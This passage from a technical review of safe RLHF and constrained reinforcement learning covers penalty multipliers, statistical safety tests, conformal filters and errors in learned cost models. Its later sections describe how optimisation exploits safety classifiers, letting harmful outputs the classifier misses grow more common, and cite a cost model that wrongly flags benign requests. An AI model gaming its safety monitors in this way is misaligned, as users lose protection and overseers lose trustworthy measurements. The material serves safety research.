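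A = (normalised reward) − η·(normalised cost),

where η is an adaptive multiplier.

In the group of eight from the table, separate normalisation keeps a helpful safe answer 2.07 points above a refusal for every value of the multiplier η. At η = 1, the refusal scores −0.91 and the flagged answer −1.87. But the refusal still gets credit for being safer than the group's average, so its score turns positive once η exceeds about 3.4. The multiplier therefore has to stay moderate if training is to discourage refusals.

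Girgis and colleagues first compared the two approaches on a 10 × 10 grid. An agent had to reach a goal while stepping on lava at most 1% of the time and letting its battery run low at most 1% of the time. Over five runs, combining before normalising drove both rates close to zero early in training, even though the multipliers were small. Normalising separately let the agent use its allowance and made learning more stable. In another run, with a 10% battery allowance, the agent trained on the combined score often failed to reach the goal.

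They also tried fixed weights. With the combined score, a lava weight of just 0.01 brought lava visits near their minimum. One likely reason is that when every attempt in a group reaches the goal, they differ only in how much lava they touched. Normalisation then scales this difference to the same size, whether the weight is 0.01 or 1.

In a driving experiment, combining first had the opposite effect, enforcing one constraint too weakly. Girgis and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter vision-language model to plan routes. They rewarded progress and comfort, and set a 99% target for avoiding at-fault collisions, staying in the drivable area and driving in the right direction. With the combined score, the weight on staying in the drivable area rose almost to its maximum, but the model stayed below the target and kept improving its progress. The table gives the benchmark's overall driving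 score, which ranges from 0 to 1.

| Training method | Real scenes | Synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| GRPO on the driving score itself | 0.612 | 0.381 |
| GRPO, tuned fixed weights, separate normalisation | 0.623 | 0.385 |
| Constrained GRPO, combined first | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| Constrained GRPO, separate normalisation | 0.774 | 0.516 |
| PPO with an adaptive multiplier | 0.737 | 0.536 |

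The driving score in the second row is the closest to a very large penalty. It falls to zero after any serious violation, however good the rest of the route, and training on it made the model worse. If every route in a group contains a violation, all of them score zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

Separate normalisation also helped on grade-school maths problems. Girgis and colleagues rewarded short answers and treated correctness as a constraint, so wrong answers stood in for harmful ones. With a seven-billion-parameter model, separate normalisation gave answers averaging 257 tokens, of which 88.7% were correct, compared with 120 tokens and 73.1% when combining the reward and penalty before normalising. The model met the 95% correctness target on its training problems but not on the test problems.

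Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't exactly preserve the original Lagrangian objective, so a developer can't simply reuse the thresholds for λ and M from earlier sections. Their weights also add up to one, so if no policy can meet one of the constraints, that constraint's weight keeps growing while the others shrink, and training can stall.

### Controlling the multiplier

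An ordinary multiplier can cycle because it keeps a running total of past violations, which engineers call integral control. The total peaks just as the cost gets back to the limit, and then pushes the cost too low. Stooke and colleagues add two terms from PID (proportional–integral–derivative) control:

λ = max(0, K_P·(current excess) + K_I·(running total of excesses) + K_D·(latest rise in cost)).

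The constants K_P, K_I and K_D set the strength of the proportional, integral and derivative terms, and the derivative term counts only increases in cost. Suppose the running total contributes 3 to λ, the cost is 30 over the limit, K_P is 0.1 and K_D is zero. The proportional term then adds another 3, so λ is 6. As soon as the cost returns to the limit, the proportional term falls to zero and λ drops to about 3, whereas an ordinary multiplier would still be at its peak. With K_D above zero, the derivative term can raise λ while the cost is still climbing towards the limit.

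They tested this on simulated robots, including a four-legged one that had to walk to a series of goals past hazards, with a cost limit of 50. They ran each setting four times. With integral control alone, the cost swung above the limit when K_I was low. Raising K_I stopped the swings but reduced the reward, because λ jumped between extremes. Adding the proportional term removed most of the swings at any K_I above 0.0001, and rewards stayed relatively high at any K_I below 0.1, so K_I worked across a roughly thousandfold range.

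The new terms add two constants to tune. They also react to noise, so Stooke and colleagues smoothed the cost estimates that feed them. Rare flags would need a lot of smoothing. In the example with batches of 512, when the true rate is 0.1%, the measured rate jumps between 0 and about 0.2%.

Sootla and colleagues later tuned PID control carefully and found no significant difference from an ordinary adaptive multiplier. In a task where a simulated car drives to goals, the average safety cost during training was 13.7 with PID control and 16.7 without it. But in the worst 1% of episodes, the safety cost was at least 83 with PID control and 64 without it. Their budget-tracking method averaged 0.22, with slightly less task reward.

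*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) avoids large penalties in training by applying the multiplier λ after training. The method leaves the trained policy's weights unchanged and multiplies the probability of each action by e^(−λ·predicted cost). After each episode, λ rises if the agent went over its cost budget and falls if it stayed under, up to a fixed cap. This lowered the average cost in all five test environments, but also lowered the final reward in four. The predictions cover only the next step, so the method can't account for actions that cause harm later. It also doesn't guarantee that the agent stays within budget.

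### Augmented Lagrangians

An augmented Lagrangian combines a linear penalty with a squared one. For an excess cost x = E[c] − d, the penalty is

(max(0, λ + ρx)² − λ²)/(2ρ),

where ρ > 0 sets the strength of the squared part. Unless x is far below zero, this equals λx + ρx²/2. Each part makes up for a weakness of the other. In the two-action example, a squared penalty alone went over the limit at any finite weight, and a linear penalty at the correct λ = 1 left every policy tied. With the combined penalty and λ = 1, the linear part cancels the reward's slope and the squared part makes θ = 0.1 the only best policy.

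The combination also tolerates errors in λ without needing a large penalty. At ρ = 10, setting λ to 0.95 gives an unsafe rate of 10.5%, while the linear penalty alone gives 100%. One update can also correct λ. Starting from λ = 0 with ρ = 10, the best policy is unsafe 20% of the time, which is 0.1 over the limit. The standard update adds ρ times this excess to λ, so λ becomes 1 and the next policy is exactly right.

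Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) use this idea in *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* Their algorithm, ALGD, trains a diffusion policy, which refines random noise into an action over several steps. They argue that an ordinary Lagrangian guides this process badly because early cost estimates are inaccurate and λ fluctuates. The squared term smooths the objective near the cost limit.

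The paper also states, as a theorem, that the change leaves the best policy's action probabilities the same at the optimal λ. This isn't true in general, because the paper applies the penalty to each action's expected cost instead of the policy's average cost. When λ is positive, the old and new penalties agree only for actions whose expected cost is exactly at the limit. In the two-action example with β = 1 and a reference policy that is unsafe half the time, the optimal λ was 3.20 and gave an unsafe rate of 10%. Applying the augmented penalty to each action with ρ = 1 reduces that rate to 6.9%. An adaptive multiplier would fall to 2.80 and restore the 10% rate, so the error matters less in practice than in the theorem.

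In experiments on simulated robots, the same diffusion algorithm kept λ steadier and met the cost limit sooner with the augmented Lagrangian than with the ordinary one. ALGD met its limits on every task Cheng and colleagues tested, with competitive rewards. But adding an augmented Lagrangian to soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm with a simpler type of policy, gave no consistent improvement, so the squared term alone doesn't explain ALGD's results.

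### Comparisons with simpler methods

Constrained policy optimization, introduced in 2017 and meant to improve on adaptive multipliers, limits each update so that the new policy should nearly satisfy the constraint. Ray, Achiam and Amodei compared the two approaches on the Safety Gym benchmark in 2019, and Stooke and colleagues report that the simple multiplier methods did as well or better. The comparison was unlikely to be biased against constrained policy optimization, because Achiam was also lead author of the paper that introduced it.

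Later comparisons mostly agree. In Sootla and colleagues' car task, the average cost was 16.8 with constrained policy optimization and 16.7 with an adaptive multiplier. In the driving experiment, PPO with an adaptive multiplier did better than Constrained GRPO on synthetic scenes but worse on real ones. On the maths problems, PPO was slightly more accurate with the largest model (89.1% compared with 88.7%) but much less accurate with the three-billion-parameter model (64.2% compared with 80.2%). PPO also requires training a value network, and Constrained GRPO does not.

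All of these simple methods adjust their penalties during training, so their success doesn't support using a huge fixed penalty. The evidence on moderate fixed penalties is mixed. Tuned fixed weights did much worse than adaptive ones in the driving experiment. In *SafeDojo*'s test on a single task, a fixed multiplier of 0.3 gave 68% task completion and 46% safe completion, while an adaptive one that started at 0.3 gave 60% and 48%. Judging by the percentages, each setting was probably tested on 50 episodes, so the difference in safe completion would be a single episode.

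## Testing a trained model against its cost limit

Training may stop well short of the best policy, so a developer can also test the trained model itself. This test requires no assumptions about the penalty, the optimiser or the network, because it uses only the model's responses to prompts held out from training.

### What a test with no flagged responses shows

Suppose a developer draws 3,000 prompts independently from those that users send and samples one response to each, and the cost model flags none of the responses. The trained model's true rate of flagged responses, p, may still be above zero. The chance of no flags is (1 − p)^3,000, which is 5% when p is 0.0998% and lower for any larger p. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is at most about 0.1%.

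Carter and Woolson (2004) give the general formula in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, which deals with small medical trials in which no patient suffers a side effect. After n clean results, the upper bound is

1 − α^(1/n),

where α is the accepted chance of a wrong conclusion, here 5%. For that α, the bound is close to 3/n.

The 0.1% is the upper bound on how often the model gives a flagged response, and a model above that bound has at most a 5% chance of getting a clean result. That 5% is not the chance that a model with a clean result is above the bound. If every model a developer tests has a rate of 0.11%, about 4% of them pass, and all of those are above the bound.

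Raising the confidence level requires far fewer additional responses than lowering the bound on the rate. With a bound of 0.1%, raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% increases the number of clean responses needed from 2,995 to 6,905. Lowering the bound to one in a million at 95% confidence increases it to about three million.

Requiring a clean test also rejects many models that meet the standard.

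| True rate of flagged responses | Chance of a clean test on 3,000 prompts |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 5% |
| 0.05% | 22% |
| 0.01% | 74% |

A model that produces flagged responses at half the permitted rate fails the test more than three-quarters of the time. With a larger test of about 7,750 prompts, up to three flagged responses still give an upper bound of 0.1%, and the same model passes 46% of the time.

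The formula also applies to InferenceGuard's 100% safety rate on Beaver-v3. Ji and colleagues used a test set of 3,400 samples. If they scored one response to each prompt and the prompts were independent, the 95% upper bound on the rate of responses over budget is 0.088%. They don't report how many responses they scored, and with only 300 the bound would be 1%. An almost-sure guarantee requires a rate of exactly zero, which no finite test can establish.

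### Independent prompts and repeated tests

The n in the formula counts independent prompts, so ten responses to each of 300 prompts don't make n equal to 3,000. If a model always gives flagged responses to some prompts and never to others, the repeats add no information, and the bound is still 1%, the same as with one response per prompt.

The bound also describes an average over prompts. If 1% of users' prompts are about weapons, a test with 3,000 prompts includes about 30 of them. If all 30 responses are clean, the upper bound for that topic is 9.5%. A developer who is particularly worried about weapons needs a separate, larger sample of those prompts.

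Repeated testing weakens the conclusion. If a developer tests 20 models on fresh prompts and each has a true rate of 0.1%, the chance that at least one gets a clean result is 64%. The standard correction divides α by the number of models, so each test needs 99.75% confidence and about 6,000 prompts. The developer can reuse the same prompts if the only feedback from each test is whether the model passed, but needs new ones after reading the flagged responses and training the next model to avoid them.

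Ji and colleagues list results for 16 combinations of method and settings on Beaver-v3. If a reader picks the safest combination after seeing the results, correcting for that choice raises the bound from 0.088% to 0.17%.

How much a clean test shows also depends on how well the cost model detects unsafe responses. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises asking how thorough the detection methods were before drawing conclusions from zero events. If the cost model misses half of the unsafe responses, a test with no flags on 3,000 prompts puts the upper bound on the unsafe share at 0.2% instead of 0.1%.

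### How HC-RLHF works

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) build a held-out test into Safe RLHF in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. Their method, HC-RLHF, follows the Seldonian framework, a general design for algorithms that must satisfy a constraint with a chosen level of confidence. A Seldonian algorithm has to meet this requirement:

P(the algorithm returns a model that breaks the constraint) ≤ α.

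The probability is over the random data the algorithm receives. The paper uses δ for this α, but in a chance constraint δ is the maximum share of bad responses. HC-RLHF uses Safe RLHF's constraint on expected cost, E[c] ≤ d.

The algorithm has five steps:

1. Split the prompts into a training set and a safety-test set.
2. Train a candidate model to maximise reward under a stricter constraint, which requires the mean cost plus K standard deviations to be at most d.
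3. Sample the candidate's response to each safety-test prompt and score it with the cost model.
4. Calculate an upper bound on the expected cost, which is the measured mean plus t·s/√m. Here m is the number of responses, s is the standard deviation of their costs, and t comes from Student's t-distribution.
5. Return the candidate if the upper bound is at most d. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

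For example, suppose the limit is 0, the costs have a standard deviation of 10, and the safety test uses 4,000 prompts. At 90% confidence, t is 1.28, so the test adds 1.28 × 10/√4,000 = 0.2 to the measured mean. A candidate passes if its measured mean is −0.2 or lower.

The constraint in step 2 is deliberately pessimistic, so that the candidate is likely to pass the test. Training evaluates many versions of the policy on the same prompts, which can make the current one look safer than it is. Chittepu and colleagues increase K to compensate. With batches of 128 responses, their formula gives a K of about 0.5, so in this example the mean cost during training must be −5 or lower.

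Penalising the standard deviation also reduces the credit for extremely safe responses. In the gradient they derive, a lower cost stops helping once a response is 1/K standard deviations below the mean, or two standard deviations when K is 0.5. Beyond that point, lowering the cost further increases the penalty. This weakens safety compensation but doesn't prevent it.

The framework treats "No Solution Found" as a safe outcome. A developer who gets this result may go back to the model from before safety training, but the guarantee doesn't cover that model. The guarantee also doesn't hold if the developer keeps training new candidates and repeating the same test until one passes, unless the developer corrects for the repeated tests.

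### What the HC-RLHF theorem guarantees

By the theorem, HC-RLHF has a probability of at most α of returning a model with an expected cost above d. The algorithm returns such a model only if its upper bound on the expected cost is at most d, and therefore below the true value. If the bound is valid, this happens with probability at most α. The argument doesn't depend on how the candidate was trained, so it holds for a penalty of any size.

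The printed algorithm compares the upper bound on the raw cost with zero, even when the limit d is not zero. In that case, a developer has to subtract d from each score first.

The proof assumes that the mean of the test scores is normally distributed. This is usually a good approximation for thousands of responses, but it can fail for rare events. Suppose a developer replaces the cost with a yes-or-no flag and sets a limit of one flagged response in 10,000. A model with twice that rate has a 45% chance of giving no flagged responses on 4,000 prompts. All the scores are then 0, so their standard deviation and the upper bound are also 0, and the model passes. The test therefore passes this model 45% of the time, even though α is 10%. When no responses are flagged, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 0.058% at the same confidence. This is above the 0.01% limit, so 4,000 prompts are too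 few to check it.

If all scores lie between known values a and b, Hoeffding's inequality avoids the normality assumption. The amount it adds to the measured mean is

(b − a)·√(log(1/α)/(2m)).

In the example above, this is 1.7 instead of 0.2 for costs between −50 and 50. For yes-or-no flags it is 1.7 percentage points, so the exact formula is much better when flags are rare.

The theorem covers only the average cost. A developer who wants to limit the share of flagged responses should count them and use the exact formula.

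A cost limit of zero also has no clear meaning in HC-RLHF, because Chittepu and colleagues train the cost model only on comparisons, without the terms that Safe RLHF uses to fix the zero point. Adding 5 to every score wouldn't change the comparisons, but it could make a model that passes the safety test fail it. The guarantee holds for the scores as given, but without safety labels it doesn't indicate how many responses people would consider unsafe.

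Finally, the theorem assumes that the mix of prompts is the same after deployment as in the test. Chittepu and colleagues warn that users may rephrase requests to evade detection, a problem covered in the next section.

### Results from HC-RLHF

In the first experiment, the researchers ran HC-RLHF 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B, a small language model, using resampled training sets of 1,000 prompts, a cost limit of 0 and an α of 10%. All 30 models met the limit on a large held-out dataset. No failures in 30 independent runs would give a 95% upper bound of 9.5% on the failure rate, barely enough to confirm the promised 10%. The evidence is somewhat weaker because the training sets came from the same data, so the runs weren't fully independent.

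All 30 candidates also passed the safety test because they were already safe, so the experiment doesn't show how well the test catches unsafe models.

The second experiment used Llama-3.2-3B, with 72,000 training samples, 4,000 safety-test samples and one run for each of five cost limits. Safe RLHF and HC-RLHF both met limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met limits of −9 and −12. One would expect this difference because HC-RLHF uses a pessimistic constraint. Safe RLHF trains toward the limit itself, so its cost can end up on either side of it.

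HC-RLHF seemed more helpful, even though a stricter constraint should reduce helpfulness somewhat. GPT-4o-mini compared the two Llama models on 100 unseen prompts, and HC-RLHF won 55 comparisons and lost 30 on helpfulness, and won 46 and lost 29 on harmlessness. HC-RLHF also used a different policy-gradient algorithm from the original Safe RLHF, which may explain part of the improvement.

### Constraining the whole cost distribution

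The mean cost can fall while the worst responses become more harmful. Suppose that 99% of a reference policy's responses have a cost of 0 and 1% have a cost of 10. After training, 99% have a cost of −1 and 1% have a cost of 50. The mean falls from 0.1 to −0.49, although the cost of the worst responses increases fivefold.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a constraint on the whole distribution of costs. Its method, RAD (Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance), compares the quantiles of the trained policy's costs with those of the reference policy's. The quantile Q(q) is the cost that a share q of responses stay at or below, so Q(0.99) separates the costliest 1% from the rest. The goal is first-order stochastic dominance, meaning that the trained policy's quantile is no higher than the reference policy's at any q. If this holds, the share of responses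 above any given cost can't increase, however severe the cost. The policy in the example fails this condition because it now gives responses that cost 50.

RAD's actual constraint is weaker. It requires

the average over q of max(0, Q_ref(q) − Q(q)) ≥ κ,

where κ is the required improvement. This counts the quantiles that improved and ignores those that got worse. In the example the average improvement is 0.99, so the policy satisfies the constraint with κ = 0.9.

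Developers can also give some quantiles more weight, for example by counting only the costliest 10% of responses, whose average cost is the conditional value at risk (CVaR). This doesn't solve the problem either. The average improvement within that 10% is 0.9, so the policy still satisfies the constraint, but the CVaR rises from 1.0 to 4.1.

The paper's corollary accounts for this by guaranteeing that the chosen risk measure falls by at least κ minus the average deterioration, which is the average of max(0, Q(q) − Q_ref(q)) with the same weights. If no quantile gets worse, the risk measure falls by at least κ. Chittepu and colleagues expect the deterioration to approach zero near the end of training but don't prove it. Limiting the deterioration directly would target dominance more reliably.

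RAD's constraint has the advantage of not depending on the cost model's zero point, because adding 5 to every score shifts both policies' quantiles equally.

The researchers tested seven weightings on Qwen2.5-3B with κ = 10 and trained Safe RLHF with a comparable limit of −10. The table shows the share of responses that the cost model scored as safe, averaged over three training runs.

| Method | Safe responses |
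|---|---|
| Reference policy | 55% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% |
| RAD, costliest 10% (CVaR) | 97% |
| RAD, three weightings that rise steadily towards high costs | 96% |
| RAD, linear weighting | 94% |
| RAD, all quantiles equally | 92% |
| RAD, quantiles near the 90th percentile | 88% |

Two of the seven versions did worse than Safe RLHF, and their results varied the most between runs. The CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but a lower average among the costliest 10%, which is the trade-off it was designed to make. It had lower rewards than Safe RLHF in most comparisons.

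Averaging only the 10% of responses with the highest cost gives each of them ten times the weight it has in the mean over all responses. But RAD still has little chance to learn from severe outputs that are too rare to appear in training.

Testing the whole cost distribution has a similar weakness. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a test with 3,000 responses can bound the share of responses above every cost level at once, but each bound is 2.2 percentage points above the measured share, at 95% confidence. The developer can get a much tighter bound on rare severe outputs by picking one severe cost level before the test. If no response exceeds that level, the bound for it is 0.1%.

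### Using held-out data to set a filter

HC-RLHF accepts or rejects a whole model. Conformal risk control can instead use held-out data to decide which of a model's responses to return. Suppose a developer samples one response to each of n prompts and has people label the responses safe or unsafe. The deployed system will return a response only if its cost score is below a threshold, and will refuse otherwise. The developer picks the highest threshold for which

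(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ δ,

where k is the number of unsafe responses in the sample that the filter would let through. With 999 prompts and δ = 1%, k can be at most 9. The added 1 allows for the worst case on the next prompt.

The chance that the system returns an unsafe response to the next prompt is then at most δ. This requires the sampled prompts and the next one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Because people supply the labels, the bound holds even if the cost model is inaccurate, though the filter then refuses more safe responses.

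The guarantee averages over the samples the developer might have drawn. An unlucky sample can produce a threshold that lets through more than 1%, and δ alone gives no confidence level for the particular threshold in use. The guarantee also averages over prompts. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that exact guarantees for each condition are generally impossible with finite samples, so researchers have developed weaker ones that can account for topics or groups.

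*Conformal Language Modeling* (2023) uses calibration to decide when to stop sampling responses and which ones to reject. Other conformal methods split a response into separate claims and remove the doubtful ones. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) objects that the remaining text may be of little use, and that repairing it with a language model can introduce new false claims. It proposes shifting the model's probabilities towards reliable and useful responses instead of editing responses afterwards.

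## When the cost model and real harm differ

Training penalises flagged outputs, and most of the tests in the previous section count them. If an output is harmful but the cost model scores it as safe, it incurs no penalty in training and passes the test. Every harmful output is either flagged or missed, so

P(harm) ≤ P(flagged) + P(harmful but not flagged).

A large penalty M can make the first term small, and a held-out test can confirm this. No penalty lowers the second term, because M applies only to flagged outputs. Increasing M can even raise the second term, because it shifts probability from flagged outputs to outputs that the cost model passes.

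### How much harm remains under an unlimited penalty

Suppose 20% of the reference policy's outputs are harmful. The cost model catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones.

| Reference outputs | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 19% | 1% |
| Harmless | 4% | 76% |

As M grows without limit, the best policy stops giving flagged outputs. If the unflagged outputs all earn the same reward, they keep their relative probabilities, and harm falls from 20% towards 1/77, or about 1.3%.

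Now suppose the missed outputs earn 0.3 more reward than the harmless ones, and β is 0.1. The best policy weights each output by e^(r/β), so the missed outputs gain a factor of e^3, or about 20, relative to the harmless ones. Harmful outputs then make up 20.1/(20.1 + 76), or about 21%, of the total. The trained policy is slightly more harmful than the reference policy, although the cost model no longer flags anything.

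| Extra reward for missed outputs | Harm at β = 1 | Harm at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 0.3 | 1.7% | 21% |
| 1 | 3.5% | 99.7% |

The penalty is still worth having. Without it, harm would settle at 83% for β = 0.1 if every harmful output earned 0.3 more reward. But no value of M can eliminate the remaining 21%.

### Why a small error can grow

If rewards lie between 0 and R, the weight e^(r/β) lies between 1 and e^(R/β). Optimisation can therefore multiply the share of missed harmful outputs, among those the cost model passes, by at most e^(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.1, this is about 22,000. (Removing the flagged outputs adds a factor of 1/0.77 in the example.)

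Developers usually measure a cost model's accuracy on outputs from the reference policy or something close to it. A worst-case guarantee that the model misses harm in at most 1% of the optimised policy's outputs would require it to miss harm in fewer than about one in three million of the reference policy's outputs. A human-labelled test set of ordinary size is too small to verify a rate that low.

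This is an upper bound, and the actual growth depends on how the reward model scores the harmful outputs that the cost model misses. If these score lower than harmless outputs, optimisation makes them rarer.

The same thing happens without training when a developer samples N responses and returns the highest-reward one that passes a safety filter. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) separate contamination, the harmful responses that pass the filter, from amplification, the extra chance of being returned that the reward ranking gives them. Suppose 1% of draws are harmful, pass the filter, and score higher than every safe response. The method then returns a harmful response 63% of the time with 100 draws and 99% of the time with 500. Selection can multiply the share of responses that are harmful and pass the filter by at most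 N, so N limits the growth here as e^(R/β) does in training.

Wachi and colleagues construct cases in which a large enough N makes a harmful choice almost certain, even though the filter and the reward model both have arbitrarily small average errors. The outcome depends on whether the responses with the very highest rewards, among those that pass the filter, are safe or harmful.

### Experiments that optimise against safety scores

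To measure the effect in real models, Wachi and colleagues sampled 256 responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to each of 714 adversarial prompts. They filtered the responses with Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, and ranked the rest with Safe RLHF's reward model. They used a separate classifier as a proxy for true harm. By that measure, the share of returned responses that were harmful rose from 9.1% with one draw to 13.4% with 256.

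They then replaced the reward model and kept the same responses and the same filter. The rate at 256 draws fell to 6.8%, lower than with one draw. In 1.6% of cases under both reward models, only harmful responses passed the filter, so the ranking made no difference. In another 11.7% of cases under the first reward model and 5.3% under the second, the method returned a harmful response because it outscored every safe one that passed the filter. The filter's error rate alone would not have predicted either result.

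The theory covers only independent draws. Wachi and colleagues suspect that step-by-step searches, which would include InferenceGuard's, amplify filter errors more than independent draws do, but they haven't tested this.

The evidence from reinforcement learning is more encouraging. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained two language models against Jev, a commercial classifier that returns the probability that a response is harmful. They first checked Jev on 267 responses that people had labelled harmful. It judged 30 of them (11.2%) harmless with a confidence of at least 0.93. It never flagged a harmless response with that much confidence, so the only confident errors a policy could exploit were harmful responses judged harmless.

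During training, they used a second classifier, Qwen3Guard, to track the share of remaining harmful responses that Jev confidently passed, and the share of all responses that were harmful and confidently passed. These can move in opposite directions. If harmful responses fall from 100 in a thousand to 20, and the ones Jev confidently passes fall from 10 to 6, the first share triples while the second falls by 40%.

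When the reward was Jev's probability that the response was safe, the number of harmful responses that Jev confidently passed as safe fell in all 11 runs, significantly in seven, though their share usually rose. When the reward also included helpfulness on harmless prompts, the success rate of a standard set of attacks on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 28.7% to at most 3.3%.

Lee and colleagues also tried a yes-or-no reward, which was 1 if Jev's probability of harm was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The amount of confidently passed harm rose in both runs. Of the rewards in the study, this one is the closest to the unsafe-output penalty. The study trained with GRPO, whose group normalisation cancels the size of a penalty when nothing else in the reward varies, so on harmful prompts the yes-or-no reward was equivalent to a penalty of any size M. One likely reason the results differed from those with the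 graded reward is that the graded reward penalises a response with a 40% probability of harm, while the yes-or-no reward doesn't. Two runs on one model aren't much evidence, but they suggest that a fixed penalty per flag may be easier to exploit than a graded one.

Even the good results may not carry over to Safe RLHF. On harmful prompts, most of these rewards depended only on whether the response seemed safe, so an undetected harmful answer earned no extra reward for being helpful. If a developer also rewards helpfulness on those prompts, undetected harmful answers get the kind of advantage that raised harm from 1.3% to 21% in the worked example.

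### What people found when they checked two cost models

Pandit and colleagues compared CS-RLHF's cost model with Safe RLHF's on 1,000 prompts. They generated one response from each trained model, scored every response with both cost models, and had human experts judge the responses that passed.

| Responses from | Cost model | Passed | Judged safe | Judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | CS-RLHF | 786 | 714 | 72 |
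| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 94 | 86 | 8 |
| CS-RLHF | CS-RLHF | 898 | 842 | 56 |
| CS-RLHF | Safe RLHF | 230 | 217 | 13 |

Safe RLHF's cost model was far too cautious on these responses. It passed only 94 of the first set, although people confirmed at least 714 as safe, so it wrongly flagged at least 620. One flagged reply told a novelist to call a locksmith, and another refused to help with social engineering because it is "dangerous and unethical". Pandit and colleagues conclude that the model reacts to keywords and disregards context.

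The CS-RLHF cost model has far fewer false alarms than Safe RLHF's, but it caught a smaller share of the harmful responses in both sets. It passed 898 of the 1,000 CS-RLHF responses, and 56 of those (6.2%) were harmful. Even if all 102 responses it flagged were harmful, it caught at most 102 of 158, or 65%. Safe RLHF's cost model missed 13 harmful responses in the same set, which contained at least 56, so it caught at least 77%. In the other set, the CS-RLHF cost model caught at most 75% and Safe RLHF's caught at least 89%.

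The table shows an eightfold difference in the number of safe responses passed (714 compared with 86), but the paper describes its cost model as about eight times more efficient at identifying unsafe responses.

A cost model that flags nearly everything gives a policy little guidance, which may be why the CS-RLHF cost model led to safer policies in the comparison of penalties. But the second term of the inequality contains only missed harm, and the older Safe RLHF model missed less harm on these prompts. The prompts came from Pandit and colleagues' test set, which probably resembled their training data more than Safe RLHF's.

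### Whether comparisons make cost models overcautious

Pandit and colleagues partly blame the false alarms on how Safe RLHF trains its cost model, which combines safety labels with pairwise comparisons. Even when both responses in a pair are harmless, one must be ranked as more harmful, and training raises its score. The number of comparisons also grows faster than the number of labels, because K responses have K labels but K(K − 1)/2 pairs. Pandit and colleagues argue that the comparisons can therefore outweigh the labels and push a safe response's score above zero.

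Their proof uses two safe responses. The safer one has a score of C₁ = −0.9, and training chooses the other score, C₂, to minimise

−N·log σ(C₂ − C₁) − K·log σ(−C₂),

where N is the number of comparisons. The first term favours a high C₂ and the second a low one. When N is about twice K, which happens at five responses, the minimum is at C₂ ≈ 0.1, so the cost model would flag a safe response.

The proof holds C₁ fixed, but real training can move both scores. The values C₁ = −20 and C₂ = −10 satisfy the comparisons and the labels almost perfectly, however many comparisons there are. The comparison term is best satisfied when C₁ is far below C₂, and the label term when both are far below zero, so the two terms don't conflict.

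The count of labels is also wrong for the loss printed in Safe RLHF, which has a label term for each of the two responses in every comparison. With C₁ still fixed at −0.9, N comparisons would give N label terms for the second response, and the minimum would be at C₂ = −0.45, which is safe.

A second example in the paper is meant to show that the loss penalizes scores that are already correct, but it puts the safe response where the more harmful one belongs in the formula. With the two in the right order, the loss is 0.44 instead of the reported 12.2.

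So the claimed flaw isn't inherent to comparisons. It could still occur in practice, because training stops early and a network can't always change one score without changing others. But the false alarms in the human check need another explanation, such as keywords or unfamiliar responses.

Li and colleagues criticise pairwise training for nearly the opposite error, underestimating the average cost. Suppose the average cost of ten robot runs must not exceed 20. Nine runs have a true cost of 10 and one has a cost of 200, so the true average is 29. A learned cost model might score the nine runs at −1 and the bad run at +3. It ranks every pair correctly and puts every run on the correct side of zero, but its average is −0.6, which satisfies the learned constraint.

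They tested this on simulated robots whose true costs were known. The table shows the true cost after training with a standard pairwise cost model, their modified model, and the true cost itself.

| Task | True limit | Pairwise model | Modified model | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 27.0 | 18.5 | 20.7 |
| Push | 35 | 41.9 | 34.9 | 36.2 |
| Button | 40 | 50.8 | 37.5 | 38.3 |

Policies trained with the standard model exceeded the true limit by 20% to 35%. Distinguishing safe runs from unsafe ones more accurately would not necessarily fix this, because an expected-cost constraint also depends on how bad the unsafe runs are.

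### When people disagree about what is harmful

The inequality treats harm as a fact about each output, but a developer can measure it only through people's judgements. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), one annotator marked 161 prompt–response pairs as harmful, and another marked 103 of the same pairs. A language model judge marked 163, which was closer to the first annotator's count than the second annotator's was. A developer who checked the judge against only the first annotator would have thought it more accurate than one who checked it against only the second.

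Different language models also give conflicting safety labels. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), several models labeled BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, and each pair disagreed on 10% to 20% of the samples. Earlier studies found more disagreement among people than among models on safety tasks, so the paper predicts that new human annotators would change at least as many labels.

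Taking the majority view gives one label per output but hides disagreement. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines posts on the boundary between hateful and merely offensive speech, and hypothesizes that safety classifiers and reward models have the same problem. Each post had only three annotators, so a real difference in values can't be distinguished from someone misreading the post.

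Disagreement among labellers limits how precise a safety claim can be. If they disagree about 10% of outputs, a claim that at most 0.1% are harmful means little unless the developer states whose judgement counts. The developer can partly address this by setting a separate, much stricter limit for outputs that nearly everyone considers dangerous.

### Unfamiliar prompts

A cost model's error rate also depends on which prompts it is tested on. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested safety classifiers on 1,300 prompts from public benchmarks and 145 new ones. The most accurate classifier overall, an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, had 91% accuracy on the public prompts but 34% on the new ones, which is worse than guessing. The classifier that generalised best dropped by only 6.3 percentage points.

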